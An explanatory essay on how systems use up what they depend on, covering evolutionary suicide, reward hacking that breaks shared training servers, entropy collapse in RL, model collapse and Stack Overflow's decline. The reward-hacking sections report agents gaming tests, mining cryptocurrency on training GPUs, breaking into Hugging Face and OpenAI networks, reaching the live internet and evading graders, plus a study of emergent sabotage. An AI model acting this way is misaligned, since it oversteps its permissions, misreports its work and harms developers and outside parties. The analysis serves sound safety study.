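### Why there are so few confirmed cases in the wild

Evolutionary suicide is common in models but has received little attention from field biologists and experimenters, according to *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems*. The paper cites only two exceptions, Fiegna and Velicer's experiment and a 2005 review by Rankin and López-Sepulcre.

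Candidates for evolutionary suicide include large body size in mammals, self-fertilization in plants and asexual reproduction in animals, all mentioned in a later review, *Approaches to Macroevolution*. A plant that fertilizes itself can set seed without a partner, but its descendants may be less able to adapt when conditions change. The evidence links such traits to a higher risk of extinction across many species. To confirm evolutionary suicide, biologists would also have to show that the trait spread because it helped its carriers against their rivals and that the population would have survived without it, which is hard to do once the population has gone.

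The lack of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence that the process is rare. Parvinen and Dieckmann point out that a huge number of species have gone extinct, and nobody can easily tell how many died out this way. But wild populations have protections that populations in a shaken tube lack. They are spread out, neighbours are often relatives, and traits that harm the population usually also do some harm to the individuals that carry them. Other traits may also evolve in response. In one model, males that harass females can drive a population extinct, but not if the females evolve resistance at the same time.

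Commercial fishing may be a more practical concern. Dieckmann and Ferrière describe a model in which a fleet takes a constant weight of fish every year, and selection favours fish that mature younger and smaller. This change can eventually drive the stock extinct. The collapse would probably look much like ordinary overfishing in the fleet's catch records.

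## Reward hacking that breaks the training or test environment

Ratzke's team moved a little of each bacterial culture into fresh liquid every day, which left most of the previous day's acid behind. Developers who train AI systems by reinforcement learning give them similar fresh starts. The system, or agent, makes one attempt at a task, called an episode, and receives a reward for how well it did. It then tries again in a clean copy of its environment (the files, tools and tests it works with). *Let It Flow* (2025), a report on a coding agent named ROME that the Chinese company Alibaba trained, lists a "Reset" command that returns an environment to its default state.

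An agent depends on a working environment to earn rewards and to learn, but some kinds of reward hacking damage that environment. A reset undoes damage to the agent's own copy of the environment, but not to anything that many copies share, such as a server from which they all download software.

### Why the reward leaves out later episodes

Reinforcement learning adjusts the agent to raise its return, which is the sum of the rewards in one episode:

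G = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + … + γ^(T−1)·r_T

Here r₁ is the reward at the first step, T is the last step, and γ is the discount factor. Damage that takes effect after step T does not lower G, even if γ is 1. Training can therefore produce an agent that values late rewards in an episode as much as early ones but disregards everything after the episode ends, like the farm manager who collects two years of bonuses and then changes jobs.

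The calculation also assumes that the agent's actions in one episode don't affect how the next one starts. This is true when the environment resets completely, but on a shared server the agent's actions may still affect later episodes, and the training method then ignores those effects.

Suppose an agent can fix software bugs in two ways, and each success earns a reward of 1. The careful way succeeds 60% of the time. The reckless way floods a shared server with requests and succeeds 80% of the time, but each reckless episode has a 5% chance of leaving the server broken, after which every episode fails. Over 1,000 episodes, a careful agent earns about 600. A reckless one breaks the server after 20 episodes on average, so it earns about 16. But in a single episode on a working server, the reckless way earns 0.8 on average and the careful way 0.6, so training pushes the agent towards recklessness.

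However, an agent usually needs far more than 20 episodes to change its habits. If nobody repaired the server, training would stop before the agent had learned much, so a habit this destructive can take hold only if somebody keeps fixing the damage. If engineers repair the server after five lost episodes, the reckless agent earns 16 in every 25 episodes, or 0.64 per episode, which beats the careful agent even in the long run. The reward doesn't include the engineers' time. If repairs take seven episodes or more, the careful agent earns more in the long run, but training still favours the reckless behaviour.

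Developers could select against models that break their servers by running many separate training runs, each with its own server, and keeping the run with the highest total reward. If nobody repaired the servers, runs that broke theirs would earn much less reward, much as the rapacious viruses in Benjamin Kerr's experiments lost out when they could spread only to neighbouring wells.

An agent's reward may give it no reason to be careful with a shared server, but that doesn't prove the agent will wreck one. A language model has read a great deal about how people look after computers, and it may be careful for reasons unrelated to its current reward.

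### When every attempt fails alike

Many language model developers use group-relative scoring, in which the agent attempts the same task several times and each attempt's credit is its reward minus the group's average. Training then makes attempts with positive credit more likely and those with negative credit less likely.

Suppose four attempts, A to D, run at the same time. Each earns 1 if its program passes the tests and 0 if it fails. If nothing goes wrong, A, B and C pass and D fails.

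| What happens in attempt A | Rewards for A, B, C, D | Group average | Credit for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| It passes and does no damage | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| It passes, then breaks the server that the others still need | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | +0.75 |
| It starts when the server is already down | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It crashes its own copy before the tests run | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 |

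Breaking the shared server triples A's credit, because the attempts it is compared with now fail. B and C get negative credit for work that would have passed, so the agent may also unlearn something useful. While the server stays down, every attempt equals the average. The credit is zero throughout, and the agent learns nothing from the failure. (Group scoring also gives no signal when an agent has stopped trying anything new, which is a separate problem.)

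Comparing each attempt with the average of earlier episodes instead would not help much. If that average were 0.8, every attempt on the broken server would get a credit of −0.8, whether the agent was careful or reckless in that attempt, so training would penalize whatever the agent did after the breakage.

If an agent crashes its own copy of the environment before the tests run, it loses the reward for that attempt, while attempts that did not crash keep theirs. Training therefore makes such crashes less likely, and an agent that often causes them will usually stop.

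Training can reinforce a risky habit even when it sometimes loses the agent its reward. Suppose the reckless way of fixing bugs never harms the shared server but has a 5% chance of crashing the agent's own copy before the tests run. If it earns an average of 0.8 per episode when there is no crash, it earns 0.76 overall, still more than the 0.6 for the careful way. Training favours the careful way only when the chance of a crash is above 25%.

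### Early programs that damaged themselves or their tests

Programs damaged their own workings long before anyone trained language models. In 1976, Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, began planning Eurisko, a program that searched for new concepts and rules of thumb in eight areas, including number theory and naval fleet design. Eurisko could edit its rules and the procedure that decided what it should do next. Lenat had hoped that it would improve this procedure, but he reported in *EURISKO* (1983) that such edits had "always resulted in bugs", partly because the program did not understand programming well enough.

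*The Expert Systems Phenomenon* (Forsyth, 1984) tells a story in which Eurisko found that rules written by people tended to be better than its own, so it created a rule to delete any machine-made rule. That rule was itself machine-made, and luckily it was the first one the program deleted. If there had been 100 other machine-made rules and Eurisko had gone through them all in random order, it would have deleted an average of 50 before reaching the one responsible.

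The story is second-hand, and Eurisko did not learn by reinforcement. Still, the story shows a program acting on a sensible observation in a way that could have destroyed most of what it had learned. Eurisko did record how long its procedures took to run, which helped it correct some badly made rules and detect when it might be stuck in an endless loop.

Later examples come from digital evolution, in which researchers copy and mutate programs and keep those that score best. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) collects researchers' first-hand accounts of surprising results. In one project, researchers tried to evolve programs whose output matched the correct answers in a reference file. One program deleted the file. The test counted a missing file as a perfect match, so every other program got full marks as well.

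This is the reverse of the broken server, where every attempt scores zero, but it affects learning in the same way. When all candidates score the same, selection can't favor working programs over broken ones. Once the file was gone, even the program that deleted it had no advantage over the others.

In another case, programs played a version of noughts and crosses on a board with no edges. One program made moves extremely far from the other pieces. When its opponents tried to expand their stored copies of the board to include those moves, they ran out of memory, crashed and lost the game. This resembles attempt A breaking the server that its rivals needed. The winning program could keep doing this because the crashes didn't stop it from running.

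Both cases are evidence that a search for high scores can find such faults without understanding them. They can't show how often this happens, because people contributed the stories that had surprised them.

### Computing power diverted from training

*Let It Flow* reports a more recent case, in which an agent used up some of the resources that its own training needed. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the agent's training servers. The team first suspected a network settings error or an outside attack. But the violations recurred over several training runs, at times that matched episodes in which the agent was running code. The logs showed that the agent had started the activity itself.

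Among other things, the agent had used the graphics processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. Mining was not part of its task instructions, nor was it needed to complete the tasks. It took computing power away from training, raised running costs and exposed the company to legal risk.

Mining is closer to unauthorized private use of the developer's processors than to destroying them. It still fits the episode-boundary argument, because slower training and a higher bill are losses to the developer and lower the agent's return only if they also interfere with its current task.

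It is much less clear why the agent did it. *Let It Flow* describes the behaviour as a side effect of using tools while reinforcement learning optimized the agent, but does not show that mining earned the agent a higher reward or became more common during training. The model had also learned from about a million public code repositories, so it may have been repeating something from them. The case is good evidence that an agent can drain the resources it depends on without instructions to do so, but it only weakly supports the claim that the reward taught the agent this behaviour.

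People dealt with the consequences, so the agent did not have to. The team sorted the incidents into categories and built new tasks containing hidden security problems. It then prepared examples of safe behaviour on those tasks for later training.

### The outage of 4 July 2026

An incident at OpenAI is closer to the broken server in the worked example. OpenAI often runs its agents in isolated virtual computers without internet access. To let them install software, it gave them access to an internally hosted package service. In May and June 2026, agents in training began using this service for things OpenAI had not allowed, such as leaving messages for one another.

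OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that by 4 July the agents' heavy, continuous activity had made the service unstable, and it went down. The security team began investigating the next day, and OpenAI had rebuilt the service by 8 July. The rebuild also wiped the agents' messages, although the team did not yet understand how much the agents had been using them to work together. Cybersecurity tests resumed, and the agents soon set up a new message board on the rebuilt service.

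The outage looks like overfishing under open access. An agent that used the service heavily got the whole benefit for its own task, while the outage affected every agent that needed the service afterwards. An agent that had already finished would have lost nothing. There is no evidence in this account that any agent was trying to bring the service down.

Unlike lichen, the service could also be rebuilt by people, who did so within days without help from the agents. The agents were in internal training and tests, and OpenAI reported that the events of that summer did not affect how its products worked. The outage therefore shows that agents can disable a service they are using, but it is not an example of a product failing for customers.

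### Agents that people stopped

An agent can also lose its support without breaking anything it needs, when the people who run it decide to stop it. This happened after OpenAI rebuilt the package service.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether they can find and use weaknesses in software. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and OpenAI thinks that some of these may have no known solution. Many agents looked for ways to cheat instead of giving up. Some broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and into part of OpenAI's research network. The unsolved tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on their message board.

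*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes what METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found when they investigated the agents' behaviour. About 1,200 agents were involved between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task, and they then spent days working together to make the scorer accept it.

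The agents gained nothing from those days of work. OpenAI found that most of them already had the correct answer, but some had read about the test online and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the agents defeated the purpose of the test and were also wrong about what their scores depended on.

A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to begin stopping the test runs. It later quarantined the weights (the stored numbers that make up a trained model) of the research model mainly responsible. It also delayed its largest training runs. In a separate case, OpenAI paused access to an internal model it had trained to work on tasks for long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that staff had seen new kinds of failure that the company's usual tests had missed.

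On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be capable enough at cyberattacks to reach the "Critical" level in OpenAI's safety rules. The pause was therefore only partly a response to agents' conduct. The largest planned training run was still on hold at the time of the announcement.

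The September pause had a different cause, which was that a research model in training reached the live internet on 20 September during a task it should have done with a stored copy of the web. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its safety case, the argument for why the run was safe, was based on the assumption that the model could not get online.

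The decision to pause training came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites over the summer, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). The timing may have added to the pressure on the company, but OpenAI gave the incident of 20 September as the cause. Training resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI had teams of agents look for ways out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

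### Why a halt differs from a breakdown

An overloaded server fails whatever anyone thinks about the agents, but a halt depends on what people notice and how worried they are. The July outage put a service out of action, yet the tests resumed within days. In September the model had gained only limited internet access, which did less direct damage to what the agents depended on, but OpenAI responded with a longer stop, halting work on all its most capable models until October.

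The September halt also affected models that had played no part in the incident. One agent can use up the trust of the people in charge for all the others, much as one fleet can exhaust a shared fishery. Some of the burdens last longer than the halt. OpenAI estimated in August that its new monitoring system used extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models used.

Stopping an agent teaches it nothing unless developers turn the halt into a reward or a penalty. If they end a run and discard its unfinished episodes, the agent never receives a lower return for what it did. The July intrusions happened during tests, which do not normally change the model, but the developers learned from them. OpenAI is now expanding its use of graders that assess how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did. These graders reward an agent for reporting that a task is broken, asking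 for clarification or stopping safely.

This makes some of the loss fall on the agent during its own episode, where training can respond to it. It works only as well as the graders do, however. If they penalize just the misconduct that they detect, training may favour agents whose misconduct is harder to detect. (A far more capable system might interfere with the grading itself, which raises further questions.)

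### How common each kind of damage is

Most reward hacking probably leaves the environment working. In OpenAI's experience, most hacks are simple shortcuts, such as finding the answer on a public website or in earlier versions of a program's code. An agent that copies an answer makes the test less useful to its developers, but the test still runs and gives a score. Breaking the environment is an unusual way to cheat because the agent often loses its reward as a result.

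Conduct that might lead people to stop an agent seems to be much more common. METR (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to finish them or to appear to have finished. Many of these actions go unnoticed or do little harm, so they don't necessarily lead developers to halt the agent. METR also knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme action to gain long-term power. When agents overstepped their limits, it was usually for the sake of the current task, as one would expect if training rewards each episode separately.

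How often agents overstep also depends on their working conditions. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model breaks into surrounding systems while attempting ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT. The July agents had worked without many of these protections, so their behaviour is a poor guide to how often a released product would do the same. OpenAI also found that complex cheating, such as searching for hidden files or the code that scored the test, became more common during one training run that contributed to the model behind the incident, and that training had rewarded some of this behaviour.

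Reward hacking can also lead to damage that earns no reward. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a language model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks that Anthropic had used to train its real models. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to reason about malicious goals, and when they used it as a coding assistant, it attempted sabotage, including of the code for the study itself. The experiment shows that an agent can learn to cheat on its tests and then try to damage other things its developers rely on, but it does not measure how often ordinary training has this result, because the researchers made cheating more likely by telling the model how to do it.

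## Training that uses up its own exploration and data

A training run can exhaust something it needs even if the agent never cheats or breaks a server. In reinforcement learning, a language model learns only from the answers it tries, and each success makes it less likely to try different ones. Language models also learn from human writing, and people may write less in public once they can ask a chatbot.

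### Buying accuracy with entropy

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and researchers call these probabilities its policy. The entropy of the policy, H, measures how widely the probabilities are spread:

H = −Σ p·ln(p)

If four tokens are equally likely, H is 1.39. If one has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, H is 0.17. The effective number of choices, exp(H), is easier to picture. It is 4 in the first case and about 1.2 in the second.

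Suppose a model attempts each problem eight times, and 5% of its attempts use a better method than its usual one. The better method will appear in about a third of the groups of eight, where the reward can reinforce it. If the share falls to 0.1%, the method will appear in fewer than one group in a hundred. When all eight attempts get the same result, the model learns nothing from the problem, as with the broken server.

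Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, measured how fast this variety disappears. They trained 11 models from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek-Math families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on maths and coding problems whose answers a program can check. On average, 73% of the total fall in entropy and 76% of the total gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. By step 800 both figures were above 90%, so the last two-thirds of training produced less than a tenth of the accuracy gain.

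They found that one equation fitted these runs closely:

R = −a·exp(H) + b

Here R is accuracy on test problems, and a and b are positive constants that depend on the model and its training data. Accuracy rises by a for each unit that the effective number of choices falls. But entropy cannot go below zero, so exp(H) cannot go below 1 and accuracy cannot rise above b − a. The table uses invented values of a = 0.2 and b = 0.7.

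| Entropy H | Effective choices exp(H) | Accuracy R | Gain still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.82 | 33.6% | 16.4 points |
| 0.3 | 1.35 | 43.0% | 7.0 points |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 47.9% | 2.1 points |
| 0 | 1 | 50.0% | 0 |

If the equation holds, a run that has reached H = 0.1 can gain only another 2.1 points, however long it continues.

Cui and colleagues also used the equation to make predictions. They fitted a and b to the first 36 steps of the Qwen2.5 runs, then predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with a typical error of about one percentage point. Three training algorithms produced the same curve. This is strong evidence of a regular pattern in runs of this kind, but it doesn't show that the loss of entropy causes the gains. Both quantities change quickly at first and then level off, so a smooth curve would probably fit them whatever the connection between them. Cui and colleagues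 warn that the law may not be universal, because other researchers had seen different patterns with other models and data.

### Why entropy falls and how to slow it

Suppose a model uses a familiar method 80% of the time and a rare one 20% of the time, which gives an entropy of 0.50. If the familiar method earns the reward and its share rises to 90%, entropy falls to 0.33. If the rare method earns the reward and its share rises to 30%, entropy increases to 0.61. For small updates under a training method called natural policy gradient, the general rule is

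change in H ≈ −η·Cov(ln p, A)

where η is the size of the update, p is the probability of an answer and A is its credit. Developers rarely train language models this way because it takes too long, but the rule for the ordinary policy gradient method is similar, with p·A in place of A. The covariance is positive when likely answers tend to earn more credit than unlikely ones. A model that has already learned from a great deal of text is usually right to favour the answers it does, so the covariance is mostly positive and entropy keeps falling.

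The usual remedy is to add a reward for entropy. When Cui and colleagues tried this, a small bonus did almost nothing and a large one made entropy explode. A bonus in between kept entropy steady but did not improve accuracy. They found that a few tokens caused most of the entropy loss. In one model, the top 0.02% of tokens had an average covariance of 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens. Their two remedies, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, act only on high-covariance tokens. Clip-Cov leaves some of them out of the update, and KL-Cov penalizes large changes to their probabilities. For a model with 7 billion parameters, average accuracy on seven maths tests rose from 38.6% to 40.4% with Clip-Cov and 40.6% with KL-Cov. For one with 32 billion, it rose from 45.8% to 50.3% and 52.2%.

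In *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead choose which attempts the model learns from. When entropy is too low, their method drops the attempts that scored above average, so the model learns what to avoid without becoming more likely to repeat what it already does. When entropy is too high, the method drops the poor attempts. The best plan they found started with high entropy and lowered it slightly over the run. Models kept improving for up to four times as long, and one with 4 billion parameters beat a model twice its size trained the ordinary way. *PAEC* (2026) describes a penalty that applies only when entropy drops below a floor, and reports results competitive with Clip-Cov.

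### Does accuracy have to cost entropy?

Later work confirms that entropy often collapses, though neither of the two results here tests the equation. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) calls the collapse common under GRPO, a widely used form of group-relative training. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the log of one search agent, whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps.

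Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, derives a more general version from a simplified model of training:

b − R = a·exp(H/κ)

The constant κ describes how many strategies are nearly as good as the best one. If the strategies just below the best are evenly spread in quality, κ is 1 and the equation is the one Cui and colleagues found. But Liu's entropy measures the spread across whole strategies, while theirs measures it across tokens, so the derivation supports their law only indirectly.

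Liu also proves that training can raise a model's success rate on the first try but lower it over many tries. Suppose strategy A is the only way to solve 70% of problems and strategy B is the only way to solve the rest. A model that uses each half the time solves 50% of problems on its first try and almost all of them within 20 tries. Training rewards A more often, so suppose the model ends up using it 99% of the time. It then solves about 70% on the first try, but only about 75% within 20. The proof requires each strategy to be the only way to solve some problems, or nearly so. If one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, the model can switch to it without losing anything.

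Two studies dispute that a model must lose entropy to gain accuracy. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) used an adjustable entropy bonus to hold a maths model's entropy near its starting level. The model's accuracy on a maths competition test kept rising and overtook that of a model whose entropy had collapsed. The law also implies that accuracy should rise as entropy falls, but the correlation between accuracy and entropy ranged from −0.89 on a coding test to +0.63 on a test of following instructions. It was close to zero on the 2025 edition of the maths competition.

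Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, went further and rewarded answers at random. When they removed the usual limit on how much one update can change a token's probability, entropy rose and accuracy often improved. With the limit in place, entropy fell and accuracy sometimes fell too. They conclude that neither entropy nor accuracy strictly determines the other. Random rewards are an odd test of a law about accurate ones, so Jin and colleagues' result is stronger evidence against the law. Cui and colleagues claimed the law only for runs in which nobody manages entropy, and it may still describe those runs well.

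Preserving as much entropy as possible doesn't solve the problem either. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026) reports that entropy was consistently rising when rewards collapsed. In *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026), the entropy of agents on tasks such as online shopping surged late in training while their rewards stalled or fell. Starting with more entropy may not help much. In *Stage-1 Controls the Entropy Regime, Not the Outcome* (2026), a model that began reinforcement learning with high entropy solved 73.4% of geometry problems within 16 tries, compared with 72.4% and 73.5% for two models that began with low entropy.

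Other researchers describe the ceiling without using entropy. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits accuracy to an S-shaped curve that levels off as developers use more computing power. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that reaching the flat part usually takes far more computing power than most training runs have. That is hard to reconcile with models that stop improving a third of the way through a run, unless differences in how the developers managed entropy explain the discrepancy.

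Using up entropy can also be sensible. If a developer wants a model that gets sums right the first time, any variety left at the end of training has little use, so using it up is closer to the farm owner's sale of the pasture than to overgrazing. Using it up is a mistake if the model settles on a mediocre method before it has tried a better one. Even then, the developer can usually go back to an earlier saved copy of the model, which no one could do with the lichen on St. Matthew.

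### Models that learn from other models

Human writing is harder to restore. Developers have begun to supplement it with synthetic data, meaning text or images that a model produced, and they also collect some of this unlabelled from the web. In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues drew attention to model collapse, which can happen when each model learns from the output of the previous one. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) explains it as a gradual loss of information about the real data.

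A bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) shows how the loss builds up. Suppose the heights of a population average 170 cm with a standard deviation of 10 cm, so the variance is 100. The first model is a bell curve with the average and variance of the heights of 100 people from that population. The second model is a bell curve fitted to 100 heights drawn from the first model rather than to real measurements. Each later model is fitted in the same way to heights drawn from the model before it.

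Each model measures the spread of its sample around the sample's own average, which lies closer to those 100 heights than the true average does. If it divides the total of the squared differences by 100, the variance it records is on average 1 − 1/100, or 0.99, of the variance of the curve it sampled. After 100 generations the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37% of the original, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6 cm. If the average stayed at 170 cm, the share of people taller than 190 cm would fall from about 1 in 44 to about 1 in 2,000. (Dividing by 99 keeps the expected variance constant, but only because a few chains of models spread very wide. A typical chain still shrinks to about 36%.)

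Rare items can also vanish altogether. If 2% of sentences contain a certain expression, a sample of 100 sentences has a 13% chance of missing it. A model trained only on that sample can't produce the expression, so no later model can learn it.

The error in the height example comes only from small samples. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists two other sources of error: a model may be unable to represent the real data exactly, and training may not find the best fit the model could represent. A distribution can also spread out over the generations instead of shrinking. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) shows this in models of the kind used to generate images, when only 10% of the data in each round was real. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that fluency and factual accuracy can diverge in language models, so fluent text may be a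 poor guide to a model's condition.

### Keeping the original data

Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that these chains discard the real data, which developers don't need to do. They found that collapse no longer occurred when models trained on the original data plus all the synthetic data generated so far.

In the height example, suppose every model keeps the original 100 heights and everything that earlier models generated. By generation t, the newest batch makes up 1/t of the total, so it moves the overall average only 1/t as much as before. The expected loss of variance depends on the square of that movement, so each generation multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/(100t²). The losses are 1%, 0.25%, 0.11% and so on, and their total never exceeds about 1.6%.

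The table also includes a chain in which each model after the first sees 99 synthetic heights and one newly measured person.

| Generation | Synthetic data only | One real height in 100 | All data kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% | 98% |
| 100 | 37% | 68% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 66% | 98% |

Even one real height in each batch stops the variance from vanishing, though it still falls by a third. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) similarly proves that collapse is inevitable for a Gaussian when synthetic data replaces all the real data, and argues that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome.

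Researchers now largely agree that replacing data and accumulating it have very different results, but they still disagree about how well accumulation protects against collapse. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites work by Barzilai and Shamir showing that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that accumulating synthetic data can still leave a model worse than one trained only on real data. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) cites cases where careful use of synthetic data improved a model and others where a small share of it did significant harm.

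Part of the disagreement is over what "collapse" means, and *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) notes that definitions vary. Keeping the real data is a good defence against models getting worse until they are useless, but it may not prevent them from doing significantly worse than a model trained on the same amount of natural data. The fear that AI will ruin itself is about the first kind of collapse, and there Gerstgrasser and colleagues have the stronger argument, provided developers keep their old data. But an archive from 2022 doesn't cover software released in 2026, so somebody still has to write about it.

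### The decline of Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer each other's questions in public. Its archive is useful training data for models that write code, and those models now answer many of the questions that people used to post there.

In *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023), del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT cut weekly posts on Stack Overflow by 16% in the first months after its release in November 2022. They compared Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful. This comparison removes the effect of anything that reduced posting equally on all the sites.

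The fall since then has been far larger. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) gives these counts from the site's public database:

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The database leaves out deleted questions. Moderators and users have had longer to delete the older ones, so the true fall is probably steeper.

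ChatGPT can't be the whole explanation, because the decline began around 2014, as The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* points out. But questions fell by about 7% a year between the peak and November 2022, and by about 70% a year after that. At the earlier rate, the site would have received about 82,000 questions in September 2026. Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall* attributes the recent fall to AI assistants that answer programmers inside the software where they write code. The early comparison with other sites is better evidence of cause than these later totals, but it is hard to think of another explanation for a fall this fast.

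The lost questions may have been the least valuable ones, since a model gains little from the thousandth question about sorting a list. Knowledge at Wharton describes Sharma and Li's study of 9.3 million questions, which found that questions on existing topics fell by 13.4% after ChatGPT's launch, while those that combined topics in new ways rose by 3.9%, or about 1,672 a month. But the data end in 2023, and by September 2026 the whole site was receiving fewer questions a month than that increase.

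Experts may also be leaving online communities. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) reports that Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that those with high reputations were withdrawing at an accelerating rate. Without them, even a good new question may not get a good answer.

Stack Overflow disputes that it is dying. In a statement reprinted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), the company's head of community cites a survey in which 64% of respondents said they visited the site less often for simple questions. Developers also reported asking harder questions and using the site to check AI answers. More than 30,000 people took the survey, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), but people who answer its surveys are probably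 more attached to the site than most programmers.

One website also can't represent all human writing. *Beyond Code* (2025) cites a study by Burtch and colleagues that found a fall in activity on Stack Overflow but no effect on Reddit, a general discussion site. People who stop posting in public may type the same questions into a chatbot, where the company that runs it may be able to learn from them but its rivals cannot.

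### What developers can see and repair

Entropy meets the four conditions for preservation fairly well. Developers can record it at every step and change the training within the same run. They want a good finished model, so they have reason to care about harm that appears only later. A company that spoils its own training run also suffers most of the harm, like the sole owner of a fishery. The training algorithm doesn't account for later harm and would continue to the ceiling, so the protection comes from the people who run it.

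Training on a text does not remove it, so developers can also store old archives and mix them with synthetic data. Telling new human writing from new synthetic text is harder, and *SynthSentry* found that earlier research on collapse offered no procedure for judging an unlabelled collection.

The supply of new public writing looks more like a fishery under open access. Suppose ten AI companies use a forum equally. Keeping it alive would cost £5 million a year and be worth £1 million a year to each company. If they shared the cost, they would gain a total of £5 million a year after paying it. A company that paid alone would lose £4 million a year, so each has a reason to wait for the others. They may also expect substitutes, such as paid experts or programs that check a model's answers automatically. If those work, the companies will lose little when the forum declines. Stack Overflow sells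 AI companies licences to its data, so they pay for some of what they use, but a fee for old answers does not by itself give anyone a reason to write new ones.

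## Language-model agents sharing a renewable reserve

Researchers have built games in which several language models share a stock that grows back, such as fish in a sea, and each model decides how much to take. An agent that runs out of fish or electricity loses only points, but researchers can run the same game many times and change one thing at a time, which nobody could do on St. Matthew Island.

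### A lake that refills every month

The best-known of these games is GovSim, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five copies of a model share a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month they choose their catches in private, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit, and the fishery ends for good if the stock falls below 5 tonnes.

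If each agent takes 10 tonnes, the 50 tonnes left grow back to 100, and the group can keep fishing for all 12 months. If each takes 12, the stock falls to 80 tonnes after one month and 40 after two, and the agents catch all that remains in the third.

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on this game and on two others with the same arithmetic, one about a pasture and one about a polluted river. Most models used up the resource in the first month or soon after. An agent that helps empty the lake at once gets 20 tonnes, but it would have got 120 over a year of restraint. The best model, GPT-4o, lasted the full 12 months in 53% of its runs, and Claude 3 Opus did so in 47%. A replication, *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, reproduced the original claims about model size.

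Many of the models seemed not to work out how their catches would affect the stock. When single models chose a catch without group discussion, even the best chose a sustainable one at most 30% of the time. Models that did better on this test also made the resource last longer.

### Four electricity users and one reserve

GovSim shows that groups of models often exhaust a shared stock, but not how scarce the resource has to be before they do. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) varied only the scarcity.

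Four copies of one model each manage a user that both consumes and generates electricity. Each user has a surplus of 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) by day and needs 10 kWh at night, of which it can switch off up to 3. It can store its surplus in a private battery or send some of it to a reserve that all four share. At night each user draws on its battery first, and its agent may then request whatever it still needs from the reserve. If the four request more than the reserve holds, each gets the same fraction of its request. The public grid covers the rest at a high price.

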